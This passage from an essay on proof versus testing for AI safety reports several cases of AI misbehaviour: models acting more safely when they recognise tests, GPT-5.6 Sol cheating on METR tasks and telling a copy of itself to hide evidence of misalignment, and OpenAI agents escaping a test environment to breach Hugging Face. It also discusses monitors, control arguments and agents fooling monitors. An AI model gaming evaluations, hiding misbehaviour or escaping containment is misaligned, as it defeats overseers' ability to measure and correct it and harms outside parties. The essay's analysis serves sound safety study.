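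They also objected that real programs keep changing. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, they imagined a "sufficiently fanatical researcher" who spends two or three years verifying a program, and argued that verifying the next version may be just as hard. They added that real software is full of patches and improvised repairs that mathematical examples leave out.

Their first objection has become much weaker. A computer can now check a tedious proof line by line, so people no longer have to read it, although they still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want. The second objection has weakened less. The person-year that seL4's developers spent on one feature is the sort of effort the critics predicted. Donaldson also reports that Amazon's cloud engineers, who use a partly automatic verifier, have seen proofs fail after small and seemingly unrelated edits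 to the code.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM in September 1988. He argued that a mathematician can prove something conclusively about a program as an abstract object, but people can learn how a program running on a physical machine behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee a program's performance, and that researchers should not pursue verification in the belief that it can.

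Ten verification researchers replied to the magazine in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said he had attacked a straw man, because he cited no one who claimed that proofs provide an absolute guarantee about physical machines, and many technical papers carefully set out the limits of verification. They also thought his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

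Fetzer answered that he had cited such claims, by the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He compared the ten to "religious zealots". He also suggested that they ride on cruise missiles that reprogram themselves in flight, to demonstrate that such programs could be verified. Peter Denning, the magazine's editor, defended publishing the article, saying that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed it and Fetzer had revised it four times.

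Despite the insults, the two sides agreed on the main point. Ardis and colleagues did not claim that a proof guarantees what a physical machine will do, and Fetzer denied having called verification useless. They disagreed about whether anyone had promised more than verification could do. That question has come up again with AI because some researchers now do make promises about the physical world.

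### Proof as a condition for running AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a proof of their own safety.

They would first use AI to discover useful knowledge and algorithms. AI would then rewrite these as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a specification. An industry-wide standard would require secure hardware to check each proof before running the code. Similar checks would control drones, laboratories and the factories that make AI chips. Once such hardware governs a device, they write, it is "provably physically impossible" for the device to break the rules. They therefore cannot use the straw-man defence of 1989.

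The plan relies on the fact that people can check a proof quickly and with little computation, even though finding it may require an enormous search. One well-known checker is only about 300 lines long. People could therefore use proofs written by an AI system they do not trust, provided they trust the checker and the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that mathematical proof is the only path to safe control of highly capable AI. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find. But the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and engineers need one that somebody has found. A system could be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety were too long for anyone to write down.

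Their better argument for the same conclusion is that people without a proof have to rely on evidence, and a clever adversary can fake that evidence or deliberately behave well during tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more flexible approach with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier may produce either a full proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system will violate the specification. They rank verification methods from 0 to 10, with standardised tests at level 2 and automated searches for failures at levels 4 and 5. Only levels 8 and above count as strong guarantees.

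For a driverless car, the specification would be a rulebook about lawful driving and physical harm, and the world model would describe the car, the road and other road users. Monitors in the car would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If an assumption was about to fail, a backup system with a simpler specification would take over. This is a sensible answer to the wet-floor problem, because the engineers don't have to assume their model is always right. But they have to know which assumptions to monitor, and the system needs something safe to do when one fails. A car can usually pull over. It's less obvious what an AI agent could safely do halfway through repairing a power grid.

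Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the delivery robot takes one step a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for one day and practically zero for a year. The robot may still be safe for a year, but the proof no longer assures it.

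The chance of an error in the model would have to be below about one in three quadrillion per second to meet Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. Nobody can establish such a figure by mathematics alone, because it depends on how well the model fits the world. A proof of safety was supposed to solve the problem that experience cannot show that a risk is extremely small, but the proof has the same problem.

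### The critics and the replies

Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do. He objects that the three-part proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather that person thought directly about what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it does not make them more likely to be true. They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a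 guarantee of safety has to cover every plan that might do harm. The system's model might also be encoded in its parameters in a form that nobody could inspect.

The two sides mostly agree about the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro never expected to verify large language models directly, and wrote that the models' inner workings look "far too messy". Omohundro has since described "gatekeepers" that stand between a model and the world. The model can run any computation, but it must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails. The model's size then no longer matters, and safety depends on what the gatekeeper's specification forbids.

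The argument about DNA synthesis machines shows how difficult it is to prove safety. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI systems should not make biochemical designs unless the designs were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, given how much human genetic material biologists still do not understand.

Omohundro says he meant a simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make only those. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine keeps to such a list. But that proof would guarantee much less than the 2023 wording suggests, and it would not cover the board's judgement about what belongs on the list. The machine also could not make harmless new sequences until the board approved them.

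Omohundro replies similarly to a more general objection, that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Computer scientists have known this since the 1930s, and the same limit applies to most interesting questions about programs. He says nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design systems that they can prove safe. He is right about software. The robot's program was easy to verify because it follows one simple rule, and engineers can often choose simple rules. They can also break a large program into parts and prove something about each one.

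But engineers cannot redesign pedestrians, viruses or other people's computers to make proofs easier. An engineer might prove that a program resists a certain kind of attack, but she could not prove that it will never trigger an undiscovered fault in somebody else's server without a description of the server that included the fault. OpenAI's agents did this kind of harm when they attacked Hugging Face. A gatekeeper could have stopped them by blocking all outside connections, but that would also rule out many of the tasks people want agents to do.

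Critics add that a proof about a machine's design does not show that the actual machine matches the design. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. This would help against some attackers, but the two researchers list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem.

The remaining dispute is whether people would accept the restrictions. Tegmark and Omohundro think the main advantage of neural networks is in learning, and that once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. This depends on extracting the algorithm from the network, which is another of their unsolved problems. Hatfield-Dodds expects that ordinary code will not match machine learning at what it does best, so developers will keep using networks. He also doubts that AI can remain a tool that only answers questions. A user could turn such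 a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action a robot should take next and sending each answer to the robot.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce, and they have been largely right about software. Donaldson noticed a large, sudden improvement with the best models of late 2025, which helped him complete a sizeable proof in a system he had never used before. He had reason to be sceptical, having moved from formal methods to testing about a decade earlier because proofs would not scale.

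Specialised AI provers have had mixed results. Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, report a success rate of 53.88% in one evaluation of a prover intended for projects like seL4. General coding agents may now do better. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code, given whole lemmas (intermediate results in a larger proof) and no special proof strategy, outperformed systems with hand-built strategies.

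The most impressive example comes from MIT, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel used in teaching. At 6,657 lines of code, xv6 is somewhat smaller than seL4, and its designers had not planned for verification. AI agents helped to write about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. This is almost 13 times seL4's ratio, partly because the proof covers the individual steps by which the processor carries out an instruction. The project took 102 days, including developing the proof framework, whereas seL4's developers had needed about a person-year for one new feature.

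A program checked the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read them. But they had to plan the work in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Proof has become much quicker for people who know exactly what they want to prove, but that skill is still rare.

Their paper also shows which problems remain when proofs take less work. The main theorem describes what the screen may show when a user types certain commands. It does not guarantee that the screen will show anything, or that one program cannot leak data to another. They suggest testing whether the system produces output by running it. They also found a bug in the official formal model of the processor. A flawless proof can still describe a processor that differs slightly from the intended one, and a processor is far simpler to model than a street.

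Cost is now the weakest objection to proof, at least for software of this size. If agents can also update proofs whenever the code changes, much of the 1979 objection will no longer apply. The objections about specifications, world models and starting facts are as strong as before.

The British government has funded both the ambitious and the modest version of the idea. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) created Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple, to build gatekeepers from world models and mathematical proofs. ARIA also funds Keystone, a project that Donaldson and his colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland have recently begun. They plan to use AI to write verified software, particularly the infrastructure that delivers language models to users. Verification would protect the programs around a model from certain faults, but it wouldn't show that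 the model's own actions are harmless. This is a much smaller goal than guaranteed safe AI, and the results from xv6 suggest it is achievable.

### The case for testing

The main advantage of testing is that it uses the real system. An engineer who runs the delivery robot on a wet floor can see it slide into the wall without a theory of friction. A proof has to describe the motors, sensors and compiler or make assumptions about them, while a test uses the real ones and so can reveal mistakes in the engineer's understanding of them.

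Tests can also reveal problems that nobody thought to specify. Someone watching the robot might notice that it always parks in front of the fire exit. A proof about its distance to the wall would not reveal this, because a proof covers only the properties that someone specified.

Testers still need a way to tell right results from wrong ones, a difficulty computer scientists call the oracle problem. Donaldson sees it as a link between testing and formal methods, since both require some idea of correct behaviour. But judging one case is usually much easier than writing a rule for all of them. Most people can recognise dangerous driving when they see it, even though they could not define it well enough for a proof.

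Donaldson's career is good evidence that testing works on large systems. Around 2014 he began experimenting with fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and checks for crashes or wrong results. Unlike his earlier methods, fuzzing worked on projects with millions of lines of code. It found real bugs, which developers quickly confirmed and fixed. He started a company that used fuzzing to test graphics software, and Google bought it.

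He also admits that fuzzing provides no guarantee and that the number of bugs it finds depends as much on how faulty the program was as on how good the method is. Proof has had practical successes too. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a kernel already in use, they found 11 bugs, some of which could crash it. Anyone who wants reliable software should use both methods where both are available. The argument for relying on tests alone is strongest where nobody can write an adequate specification, as with a driverless car in traffic or a general-purpose AI agent.

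### From tests to staged release

Testers can't imagine everything that users will do. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in great detail for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They cite this as evidence that tests are inadequate. Supporters of iterative deployment could cite it in support of their approach, because releasing the system exposed flaws that testers had missed.

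Developers who deploy iteratively treat real use as a further stage of testing. They limit early releases to a few people or tasks, and relax the limits as they fix the faults that appear. Each failure becomes a test for later versions, so the tests gradually become more like real use.

Suppose a driverless car has a fault that causes one crash in every 100,000 trips. If the maker releases it everywhere at once and people take a million trips a day, there will be about ten crashes a day, or about 70 if the engineers need a week to find the cause. If the maker instead limits the first release to 1,000 trips a day, the first crash will come after about 100 days on average, and the engineers will probably find the cause before there is a second.

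This works only if the failures are small enough to survive, somebody notices them and connects them to the system, and the developer can withdraw the faulty version. Failures of the missile defence that Parnas criticised might not have been survivable, since its first real use would have been in a nuclear war. A developer can't withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download. An AI system that behaved well until it had enough power to do serious harm would reveal no fault at any early stage.

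In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that a proof about one version of a program may be of little help with the next. The same objection applies to a record of safe use. If a car maker changes one line of its braking software, most of what it learned from earlier trips probably still applies. But AI developers often release a new frontier model because it can do things the previous one could not, and earlier use provides the least evidence about those new abilities.

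## What testing can and cannot show

Statisticians can calculate how strong a claim a record of safe use supports if each test resembles real use and no test affects another. Driverless cars come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but frontier models are much further away, partly because some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

### How many safe trials a claim needs

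If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so an engineer who sees 1,000 successes cannot rule out that failure rate. The same system has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

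If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is close to e^(−pn), which equals 5% when pn is about 3. So n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Raising the confidence to 99% takes only about 50% more trials, but showing that the rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

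Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to go about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

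A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths to about 580 million. It takes far more driving to show that the cars are slightly safer than people. Over 20 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 218 deaths, and cars that were 10% safer would cause about 196. If the cars were in fact no safer than people, chance alone would produce a total that low about 7% of the time, so even 20 billion miles would not quite meet the usual 95% standard. Yet Kalra and Groves found it worthwhile to allow the cars when they are 10% safer than people.

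Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before driverless cars went on sale. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead. He read from their graph that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes is a sensible shortcut if crashes in driverless cars are about as likely to kill as other crashes. It could mislead people about a car that avoids most minor crashes but has a rare fault at high speed.

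Some systems have to meet much stricter limits than cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft control software. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, the same rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Stuart Russell's limit on extinction risk, one in 100 million a year, would require 300 million years of testing without a failure.

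The two NASA researchers also looked for shortcuts. Reliability growth models predict the finished program's reliability from the falling rate at which testers find bugs, but they still require too much testing. Another approach has separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can take over when another fails. Suppose tests show that each of two versions fails about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if just one failure in 1,000 affects both versions, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. Engineers would need hundreds of millions of hours of tests to rule out shared failures at that rate. Richard Lipton's plan to buy missile-defence software from different suppliers would have faced the same difficulty.

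Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Engineers usually know something about a system's safety before they test it. In a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one researcher objects that nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much a record of safe driving adds to the confidence people already had.

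Suppose a car either has no serious fault or has one that causes a crash every 100,000 trips on average. A car with the fault would have a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trips without a crash. The effect of 300,000 safe trips depends on how likely people thought the fault was beforehand:

| Chance of the fault before the trips | Chance after 300,000 trips without a crash |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
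| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 31% |

Good design work therefore reduces the amount of testing needed, but somebody has to justify the initial level of confidence. The same researcher admits that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it.

### Changed software and hostile users

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. If a car maker completes 275 million miles without a death and then installs an update, the old miles are no evidence about faults the update introduces. Engineers can test the changed part more heavily and assume that the old record still holds for the rest, but that assumption is a judgement about the design that the mileage cannot confirm.

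The calculations also hold only if the tests sample the situations the system will meet. An attacker will choose the inputs that make it fail. Suppose a million randomly chosen prompts produce no dangerous answer from an AI model. The rule gives an upper bound of three dangerous answers per million prompts. If a strange phrase switches off the model's safeguards, random testing would almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who knows the phrase can get a dangerous answer every time, and so can everyone else once the phrase is published.

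Testers can respond by acting as attackers, which is called red-teaming. This finds faults that random tests would miss, but the 3/n rule does not apply to its results. If a red team tries for a month and fails, that is good evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and ideas, but much weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence agency or what thousands of users may think of.

A low failure rate may also be less comforting when a system is heavily used. If people send a billion prompts a day to the model in the example, three dangerous answers per million would mean 3,000 a day. That many rude answers might be tolerable, but not that many answers that help somebody make a weapon.

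### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence on testing in real use comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

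| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The comparison covers crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars were in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected for human drivers, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions that caused an injury, at 48% (88 crashes against an expected 169). This makes sense if the car behind often causes such a crash, since Waymo's software controls only one of the two cars.

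These results come from the company that sells the rides, but outsiders can check much of the work. American regulators require Waymo to report its crashes, anyone can download the data, and peer-reviewed journals have published the methods. In a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. The reduction has since held steady while the distance has grown almost fivefold and the software has changed many times.

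Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo, but their effects are too small to explain the result. For example, drivers do not report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag figures include no such adjustment and show equally large reductions.

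The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see another limit in the cars' reliance on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive. It seems unlikely, though, that such drivers match Waymo's cars on serious crashes, since they would need to have about 95% fewer than the average driver.

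The record shows very little about deaths. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths alone, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its percentages imply about three crashes in the combined category, compared with about 58 expected. If none of the three was fatal, the 95% upper bound on fatal crashes is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the 2016 human death rate. If all three were fatal, the bound rises to 2.9. The data are therefore compatible with a fatal-crash rate far below the human death rate or well above it.

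Cars that cause 95% fewer serious crashes very likely also kill fewer people. Waymo's researchers found some further evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation contains only the hazards its designers know about. A rare fault that killed one person every 200 million miles would probably have caused only one or two deaths so far, and nobody could reliably tell those deaths apart from bad luck.

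Waymo could not have collected this crash data before deploying its cars, so its managers had to decide on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. The data later showed that their decision was good. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly cite this as a success. The approach worked here because most failures were small and easy to count, and because crash reports existed for a comparable group of human drivers.

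### Models that behave better during tests

Unlike a car, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that covert actions became rarer when a model believed it was being tested and more common when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the models recognising the tests.

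Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the rest. Researchers who run 10,000 tests will see about ten failures and estimate a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. If the model recognises every test, they will see no failures. Running more tests would then make the results more misleading, because the upper bound from the 3/n rule would keep falling while the true rate stayed at 1%.

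Newer models also reason about their tests. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment (METR, 2026). OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

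METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour, because OpenAI's staff would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR's researchers would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, since it might have learned to hide them. They want access to a developer's internal systems to check whether such a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour. This reasoning is sensible, but it makes tests much less reassuring, because tests alone can't show whether a clean result came from a safe model or a deceptive one.

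Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or check what models do in real use. OpenAI has also proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which training or release stops, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But researchers detect recognition mainly by reading a model's reasoning, so a model that recognised a test without writing this down could stay below the threshold.

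### One model, three measurements

METR's testers could not settle what counted as success when they evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

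| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The longest tasks strongly affect the estimate, and cheating affected several of them. If the model fails these tasks, its success rate appears to drop within the range that METR can measure. If it passes them, the estimate depends on extrapolating to tasks far longer than any in the set. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide.

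More runs would not have resolved this. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is right for a customer who wants honest work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the resulting figure, 11.3 hours, puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But someone who wants to know how much damage a model could do might count some of the cheating as evidence of skill, since finding a way around restrictions is useful for an attack. Even then, 270 hours would not be a measure of ability, because copying a hidden answer does not show that the model could have worked it out.

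METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it relies less on METR's own measurements than readers of an independent evaluation might expect. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although it said the review had not changed its conclusions.

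### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, a test of this kind harmed a company outside the laboratory. OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities in what it believed was an isolated environment, but the agents got out and reached Hugging Face's live systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). In a brief investigation published in August, METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

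OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents it had been testing were probably responsible.

People usually argue for testing on the assumption that failures do less harm in a test than in use. This is true of a beam that breaks in a laboratory, but less true of a test of how much damage an AI system can do, because the system has to be able to use its dangerous abilities during the test. With a stronger system, the result matters more and an escape would do more harm.

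OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and separates the whole computing cluster from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it can find and close gaps. These precautions are sensible, but customers want agents that can use the internet, and an agent's behaviour in a sealed environment is weaker evidence of what it will do with a live connection. Developers therefore have to choose between realistic tests and safe ones, or move gradually from safe tests to realistic ones, as OpenAI does with its staged releases.

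Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test. The security researcher Sean Heelan, quoted by thezvi, thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and tries to keep incidents to a minimum. Heelan would start by requiring a guarantee that training will not interfere with other businesses, and leave OpenAI to work out how to provide it. The blogger thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. This seems fair for a few hours of disrupted service, but it does not cover a test that could damage much of the internet, because no company could pay for that.

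OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. In a statement on 18 August, it said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A promise to test before release therefore does not address all of the risk, because a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm during the test.

### Building a safety case

Supporters of testing do not usually claim that one test is enough. They would combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could use to show that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

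- **Inability.** The system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Tests of its abilities are the main evidence, so METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol weakens this argument directly.
- **Control.** The system could do harm, but containment and monitoring would stop it. Red teams can attack these measures to see whether they hold.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could do harm even with the controls in place, but it would behave well. This argument suffers most when models recognise tests.
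- **Deference.** For far more powerful systems, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have good reason to trust. This only moves the problem to the advisers.

OpenAI's proposal of September 2026 relies mainly on control and trustworthiness. The company would remove tasks that reward cheating from the training data, and penalise models that exploit their test environments. Automated graders would not see a model's written reasoning, so that training gives the model no incentive to disguise it. The Indian Express also describes tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and live monitoring that can pause a run before it does harm. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and does not cover deployment.

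thezvi lists the organisational side of the proposal. Staff would write down their dissent by imagining in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each have to approve it. After a serious incident, OpenAI would look for the cause and publish what it learned.

A safety case can make some very strong claims testable by breaking them into parts. Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent will escape unnoticed in fewer than one in 100 million runs. Testing this directly would take 300 million runs without an escape. The developer could instead try to show three things: that the agent attempts to escape in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeed, and that the monitors miss fewer than one in 100 successful escapes. Multiplying these gives one in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, the developer needs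 about 3,000 ordinary runs, 3,000 staged attempts and 300 staged escapes, or 6,300 trials without a failure. (Each bound could still be wrong, so the confidence in the combined figure is somewhat below 95%.)

The saving depends on the assumptions used to combine the parts. An agent clever enough to get past the containment is probably also better than average at fooling the monitors. If the monitors miss half of such agents instead of one in 100, unnoticed escapes become 50 times more common, rising to one in two million runs. The first figure is worthless if the agent behaves well in the 3,000 ordinary runs because it recognises them as tests. Staged escape attempts show only how well the containment resists methods the red team thought of.

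Besides listing safeguards and test results, a convincing safety case would have to state which harms it covers, how likely each is, and which system it applies to, including the system's tools and access. It would also need evidence that the tests resemble real use and that the safeguards do not share a weakness. It should say which new result would make the developer withdraw it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives the job of making this case to developers of frontier models, not to companies that build products on top of them. Somebody would still have to show that the argument holds for those products.

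Even a thorough safety case would assume that its writers had thought of every important way the system could fail. thezvi worries about this "enumeration pattern" and doubts that all of OpenAI's guidelines together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants developers to count it as an incident when a model intends or attempts to do something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion statistically too, because attempts are more common than successes and so provide much more data.

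Waymo also uses a safety case. It sets criteria for each kind of hazard before releasing new software, and can later check its crash record to see whether the criteria were strict enough. AI developers can do the same for small, frequent failures, such as agents that exceed their instructions, but not for loss of control, because the first clear evidence that the safety case was wrong might be a catastrophe.

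Outsiders could check a developer's argument that its models are safe. By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it had signed agreements with four independent assessors to examine its models and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

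The four claims are well chosen, because each covers a weakness in the others. If a model recognises the tests, for example, records of its internal use may still show what it does when it does not expect to be tested. But all four claims depend on researchers being able to detect subversion, and a model that hid its reasoning could undermine the evidence for all of them.

OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the missing material affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore have to trust Apollo's judgement on the points where they most want to see the evidence.

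## The expectation of a quick technical fix

A gap in a safety case matters less if engineers can fix the fault before it does much harm. In 1985, John McCarthy expected programmers to have time to fix faults while other engineers built the weapons. Some AI researchers are similarly hopeful today. They may think that AI's faults are ordinary engineering problems, that society will adopt AI slowly enough to adjust, or that AI will do much of the safety research itself.

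### Jet engines and guardrails

Yann LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet by then, so nobody could have answered. Engineers later made jets extremely reliable through decades of small improvements, without first discovering a general theory of safety.

LeCun also proposed a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system would predict the results of its possible actions and pick the one that best meets its objectives. Some of these objectives would be fixed guardrails, applied to every choice of action. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against swinging a knife when somebody is nearby. A user could not talk the robot out of this rule, because it would be part of the calculation that selects each movement. Language models, by contrast,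 mostly learn their limits from examples, and a clever prompt can get around those limits.

But like a proof, this design protects people only if engineers write the right rules and the system has an accurate picture of its surroundings. Developers also do not build today's frontier agents this way, so it cannot fix the systems people already use.

The history of jets partly supports LeCun. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen by well over 90% since the early years of jet travel. But the first jet airliner, the British Comet, shows how a quick fix can fail. A Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people. Investigators suspected a fire, engineers made dozens of modifications, and flights resumed in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21 people. Engineers found the real cause, metal fatigue, only after putting a whole fuselage in a water tank and varying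 the pressure until it burst.

The aviation industry could recover from this mistake because each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. Metal also weakens the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it, while an AI model may behave differently when inspected.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society to have decades to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

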